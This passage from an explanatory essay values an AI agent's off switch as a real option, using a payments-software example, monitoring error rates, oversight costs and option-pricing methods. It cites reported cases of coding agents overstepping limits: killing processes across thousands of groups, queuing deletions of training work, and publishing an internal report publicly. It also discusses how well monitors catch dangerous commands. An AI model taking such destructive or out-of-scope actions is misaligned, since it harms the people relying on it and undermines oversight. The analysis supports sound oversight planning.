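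Public authorities also need switches they can use selectively, and they had none in June. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. That would make a future order easier to carry out, though an order based on nationality would still require companies to collect and check everyone's identity documents.

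## How would an organisation put a price on a switch in practice?

Suppose a company has an AI agent that maintains its online payment software by fixing faults, updating components and releasing new versions. The company wants to know how much to spend each month on being able to shut the agent down. As in the running example, the agent is worth 10 units more than the fallback on average, with a standard deviation of 20 units, where each unit is $1,000 a month. These figures are invented, but a real company could estimate its own in the same way.

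### Defining the switch and listing the losses

The company first has to decide which controls it is valuing. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes an AI agent's kill switch as a set of layers. A hard stop cuts the agent's connections and revokes its access keys. A quarantine suspends one task, a circuit breaker halts the agent automatically when it passes a limit such as a spending cap, and a rollback restores an earlier state. All of these should operate outside the agent's reasoning, and the agent should lock itself if it loses contact with them. The company should value only the layers it has tested, because, as *Regulating AI Agents* warns, kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions.

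The fallback here is a group of engineers who can take over the payment software. Its value is what they could achieve with the access and knowledge they have on the day of a shutdown.

Next, the company lists the losses a shutdown could prevent. Ordinary disappointments, such as poor fixes and slow releases, belong in the bell curve, but disasters need their own entries. Anthropic gives two examples of potential disasters from its internal use of coding agents, both stopped by an automated check. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of chips. In the other, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

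Published rates for such events need careful interpretation. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither figure is the chance of a disaster in an ordinary month.

### From 3.96 to 0.68

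The textbook value of 3.96 applies to a perfect switch and an overseer who learns everything in time. To correct that value, the company needs five estimates in addition to the carrying cost.

| Input | Where the company could get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of the agent's value | Past results and engineers' forecasts | 10 and 20 |
| Share of variance resolved in time | The squared correlation between estimates at past reviews and eventual results | 50% |
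| Chance that the overseer orders a warranted shutdown and it works | Unannounced drills | 80% |
| Sunk harm | Timelines of past incidents | 20% |
| Good runs stopped by mistake | Drills in which nothing is wrong | 5% |

Earlier sections derived the corrections for resolved uncertainty, error rates and sunk harm. Together they remove most of the value.

| Correction | Calculation | Switch value |
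|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.96 |
| Monitoring resolves half the variance | The formula with a standard deviation of 14.1 | 2.00 |
| 80% of warranted shutdowns happen | 0.8 × 2.00 | 1.60 |
| A fifth of the harm is already sunk | 0.8 × 1.60 | 1.28 |
| The overseer stops 5% of good runs | 1.28 − 0.05 × 12.00 | 0.68 |

The 12.00 in the last row is what the company would give up by stopping every run that looked better than the fallback. If the overseer stopped about 11% of these runs, the switch would be worth nothing.

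This calculation can easily count detection twice. The 50% is for what monitoring reveals, while the 80% is for what happens after monitoring has shown that a shutdown is warranted. Suppose the company instead planted hidden faults and found that 80% of them led to a working shutdown. That figure already includes detection, so the company should apply it to 3.96 rather than 2.00. With the other corrections unchanged, the switch would be worth 1.83, and using 2.00 would understate its value by more than half.

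Most published error rates for coding agents include detection. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a company should measure its overseers under their normal workload.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for an earlier version of the check, in which a fast filter flagged actions and slower reasoning then reviewed them. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The full check missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. If these rates applied to shutdowns in the example, with a fifth of the harm sunk, the switch would be worth 1.77 with the filter alone and 2.57 with the full check. But after a mistaken block, the agent usually only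 has to retry. If a mistaken block cost less than about 29% as much as a mistaken shutdown, the filter alone would be better. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

### The loss that decides the answer

Now add a separate disaster, such as the agent destroying payment records. Suppose it has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each month, would cost 2,000 (or $2 million), and the switch would avert it half the time. This adds

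0.5 × 1/500 × 2,000 = 2.0

to the switch's value, which brings the total to 2.68. The one-line estimate for the disaster contributes about three times as much as everything else. "Half the time" already covers noticing the problem, ordering the shutdown and stopping the agent before the damage is done, so the company shouldn't apply the earlier corrections again.

The 1-in-500 chance is also the input the company knows least about. To be 95% confident that the true chance is no higher, it would need about 1,500 months, or 125 years, without a disaster. A hundred similar agents could accumulate that record in 15 months, but only if they faced the same dangers and nobody changed them in the meantime.

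The effect of this chance on the switch's value depends on whether the company could decline to use the agent.

| Monthly chance of disaster | Agent's value without a switch | Agent's value with a switch | Added by the switch if the company can decline | Added by the switch if it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 9.60 | 10.48 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 500 | 6.00 | 8.68 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
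| 1 in 200 | 0 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| 1 in 100 | −10.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 10.68 |
| 1 in 50 | −30.00 | −9.32 | 0 | 20.68 |

If the company can stay with its engineers, the switch is worth most when the chance is 1 in 200. Above 1 in 200, the company should not run the agent without a switch, and above about 1 in 94 it should not run the agent even with one. A very high figure for the switch's value may therefore be a sign that the company should stop using the agent.

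The other inputs matter much less. If monitoring resolves between 25% and 75% of the variance, the ordinary part of the value ranges from about zero to 1.29.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale when he estimated how much the United States should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. As Gilson (2026) reports, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, which the average alone would not have shown.

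The company should therefore report the break-even cost, which is the highest carrying cost at which the switch is worth keeping, together with a range. Here the break-even cost is $2,680 a month, with a range of $880 to $5,680 for chances of disaster between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. Working backward from the actual cost also helps. A switch that costs $2,000 a month to keep is worth keeping if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 760.

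### What does oversight cost?

Few published figures help in estimating the carrying cost. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers using software agents, notes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

The most specific estimate is in *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey, which puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer service agent in a bank. Most of the rest is spent on the AI model. In another of its examples, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling that number adds about $5,000, or $2 per extra customer. If the same share applied there, oversight would account for about $1.50 of that $2. The share probably doesn't apply to the payments agent, because generating code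 takes much more computing.

Automated monitoring takes less human attention but still costs money. According to OODA Loop's *AI agent evaluations*, an executive at a monitoring company says that using a second language model to check an agent can cost more than running the agent. Better design can reduce this cost a lot. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what looked risky. Somebody still has to review the alerts, and the company has to store the logs.

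For human approvals, *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a simple formula. The expected operating cost of a case is

(cost of an autonomous decision × number of decisions) + (extra cost of a human decision × number sent to a human).

Only the second part belongs in the carrying cost. Suppose the payments agent makes 2,000 decisions a month, and sending one to an engineer costs an extra $5, or about three minutes at $100 an hour. Sending 10% of them costs $1,000 a month, more than the switch's ordinary value of $680, while sending 2% costs $200. The paper also adds a penalty for errors the agent makes on its own. A company that has already counted those errors among the losses the switch prevents should leave the penalty out.

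Waiting for approval also slows the agent down. Anthropic says business customers who adopted automated review ship about 25% more code changes. If automated review caused the whole difference, manual approval had been reducing their output by a fifth. The real effect may be smaller, because early adopters may already have been more productive. But if approval reduced the agent's average advantage of $10,000 a month by a fifth, the payments company would lose $2,000 a month. This could be the largest cost of the switch, and it may not appear in the oversight budget.

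Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose scoring agents by the value they deliver minus a weighted penalty for the oversight they need. This would make the burden of oversight visible, but someone has to choose the weight. Also, if a company left averted disasters out of the delivered value, less oversight would always improve the score.

### Why there is no single correct price

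The switch has no market price, because nobody trades an asset that rises and falls with the value of one company's payments agent. Borison argues that this is normal for real options, since there is little reason to expect the value of a particular factory or research project to track the price of a particular share.

Borison shows how much the choice of inputs can matter by valuing one option twice, each time applying the Black–Scholes formula correctly. A firm is offered, for $20 million, the right to develop a gas field in two years' time for $175 million. Based on the share price of a similar gas company, the field is worth $157 million and the option $19 million, so the firm should turn it down. Based on general industry estimates, the field is worth $225 million and the option $71 million, so the firm should buy it.

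Financial theory can sometimes narrow the range. *Beyond Arbitrage* rules out prices that would give an investor an implausibly good return for the risk, which leaves a smaller range rather than a single price. That range is useful when traded assets track most of the risk, but they track almost none of the payments agent's risk.

*Valuing Risky Projects* (Smith and Nau, 1995) combines option pricing with decision analysis for such cases. The company uses market prices for any risk it can hedge by trading and its own probabilities for the rest. It would use its own probability that an agent destroys a database, because it can't hedge that risk by trading.

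A risk-averse company has to include its risk aversion in the calculation. Grasselli (2011), in *Getting Real with Real Options*, does this for an investment opportunity by finding the price that would leave the investor equally well off with or without it. Being able to wait has value even when the investor can't hedge any of the risk, but this value falls quickly as risk aversion rises.

An off switch can behave differently because it works partly as insurance. Suppose a company in the running example has the perfect switch and would pay about 4 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 20. Under Grasselli's type of utility function, this risk aversion reduces the value of deploying with the switch from 13.96 to 11.96. It reduces the value of deploying without the switch by more, from 10 to 6, so the switch adds 5.96 instead of 3.96.

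For large losses, this choice can matter more than anything else. Under the same utility function, halving the 1-in-500 chance of losing 2,000 is worth about 35 instead of 2. But the function also implies that a company should be willing to pay about 1,690 to remove that chance entirely, which few companies would do. A level of risk aversion that seems reasonable for ordinary losses may therefore give absurd values when applied to disasters.

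The discount rate matters less when the switch's benefits and costs both recur every month, because it affects them equally, than when the company has to pay at the start. For example, a switch that yields a net benefit of 20 a year for ten years would justify an initial outlay of up to 171 at a 3% discount rate, but only 123 at 10%.

Companies often discount riskier projects at a higher rate. This is dangerous when valuing a switch because a high rate makes distant losses look small, so a riskier agent would appear to need less protection. Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, prefers to adjust each source of risk separately and discount at the risk-free rate. In Smith's oil example, this gives future operating costs more weight than a 10% discount rate does.

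### Trees or simulation?

A decision tree is enough for the calculation so far, which has one shutdown decision and a few outcomes, and it lets everyone involved see which number produced the answer. Trees become unwieldy when the decision repeats. Smith notes that with 30 periods, a tree in which the value can only rise or fall has more than a billion nodes, while a lattice, which merges branches that reach the same value, has 465. But merging works only if the way a value was reached doesn't affect what follows.

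The Datar–Mathews method, developed by a finance professor and an engineer at Boeing, suits a single decision and allows the values to follow any distribution, not only a bell curve. The analyst simulates a project's profits and launch cost many times, discounts each at its own rate and subtracts the cost from the profits. The analyst then replaces negative results with zero and takes the average. For an off switch, the analyst would subtract the agent's value from the fallback's in each simulation and average the results in the same way, counting negatives as zero.

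This method overvalues the switch if the analyst assumes the overseer will know each simulated run's final result when deciding. Simulating the agent's true value gives 3.96, while simulating the estimate the overseer will have at that point gives 2.00.

Smith found a similar mistake in the volatility that Brandão and his co-authors used for an oil project. Their simulation resolved all future uncertainty at once, but they treated the result as one year's uncertainty. They therefore got a volatility of 46.6% a year, while 25.5% matched the original model better. Using the lower figure reduces the value of the options to buy out a partner or sell the project from $40.9 million to $19.7 million.

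Least-squares Monte Carlo avoids this kind of hindsight and can handle repeated decisions. In *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, Longstaff and Schwartz (2001) use regression to estimate the value of continuing, using only what the holder knows at each date. For the payments agent, the analyst could simulate several years of fault rates, incidents and repair costs. The analyst would then work back from the last month, using a regression to predict the agent's future value from each month's figures. The simulated overseer would shut the agent down when the prediction fell below the fallback's value.

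In Smith's version of the oil project, the owner uses a regression on the oil price and operating cost to decide when to sell, buy or carry on. Following this rule raises the project's expected value from $392 million to $421 million. Because a person could actually follow the rule, its expected value can't exceed that of the best possible rule. The method works well with many uncertainties, but each extra decision needs more regressions.

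Simulation gives imprecise estimates for rare disasters. In 10,000 runs, a disaster with a 1-in-500 chance happens about 20 times, and the switch averts about ten. Averting disasters adds 2.0 to the switch's value, but the standard error of that estimate is about 0.63, almost as large as the switch's ordinary value of 0.68. The company should calculate the disaster's contribution separately, as a branch of a tree, and simulate only the rest. For most companies, a tree with good estimates will probably be more useful than a sophisticated simulation with poor ones.

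### When should a minimum requirement replace the price?

In some industries, operators must take certain safety measures even if they can show that the measures cost more than they are worth. US design rules for nuclear power plants require two independent systems for controlling the reaction, based on different principles. Rules for large airliners require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The recent-practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators are also minimums of this kind.

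A minimum makes the most sense for an AI agent when a rare loss dominates the calculation, nobody can estimate its probability to within a factor of ten, and much of the loss would fall on outsiders. The answer then depends mostly on which probability is chosen, and the company has a reason to choose a low one. For the payments agent, a regulator might require a shutdown that works without the agent's cooperation, backups that the agent can't reach, and regular unannounced drills.

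The main objection is that a minimum still implies a price without stating it. Suppose these requirements cost $5,000 a month, provide the ordinary benefit of $680 and reduce the monthly chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000. They are worth their cost only if the disaster would do at least $4.32 million of damage. Gilson notes that the US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when setting safety rules. By that standard, the requirements are worth their cost if the disaster would probably kill somebody. If it would only interrupt payments for a day, at a cost of $500,000, their net cost of $4,320 a month is more than eight times what the reduction in risk is worth.

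A uniform minimum can also direct money to the wrong places. Srikumar and Nguyen argue for matching monitoring to risk, since an agent that summarises meetings doesn't need the same attention as one that checks loan applications. Minimums can be too vague as well. The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, but that requirement doesn't by itself specify how many faults a company's overseers must catch or how quickly.

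Regulators can answer much of this objection by setting different minimums for different levels of risk and publishing the loss that would justify each one. Critics could then dispute these figures openly. The company would still need its own calculation to decide whether to go beyond the minimum, for example by paying for a faster shutdown or keeping more engineers on standby.
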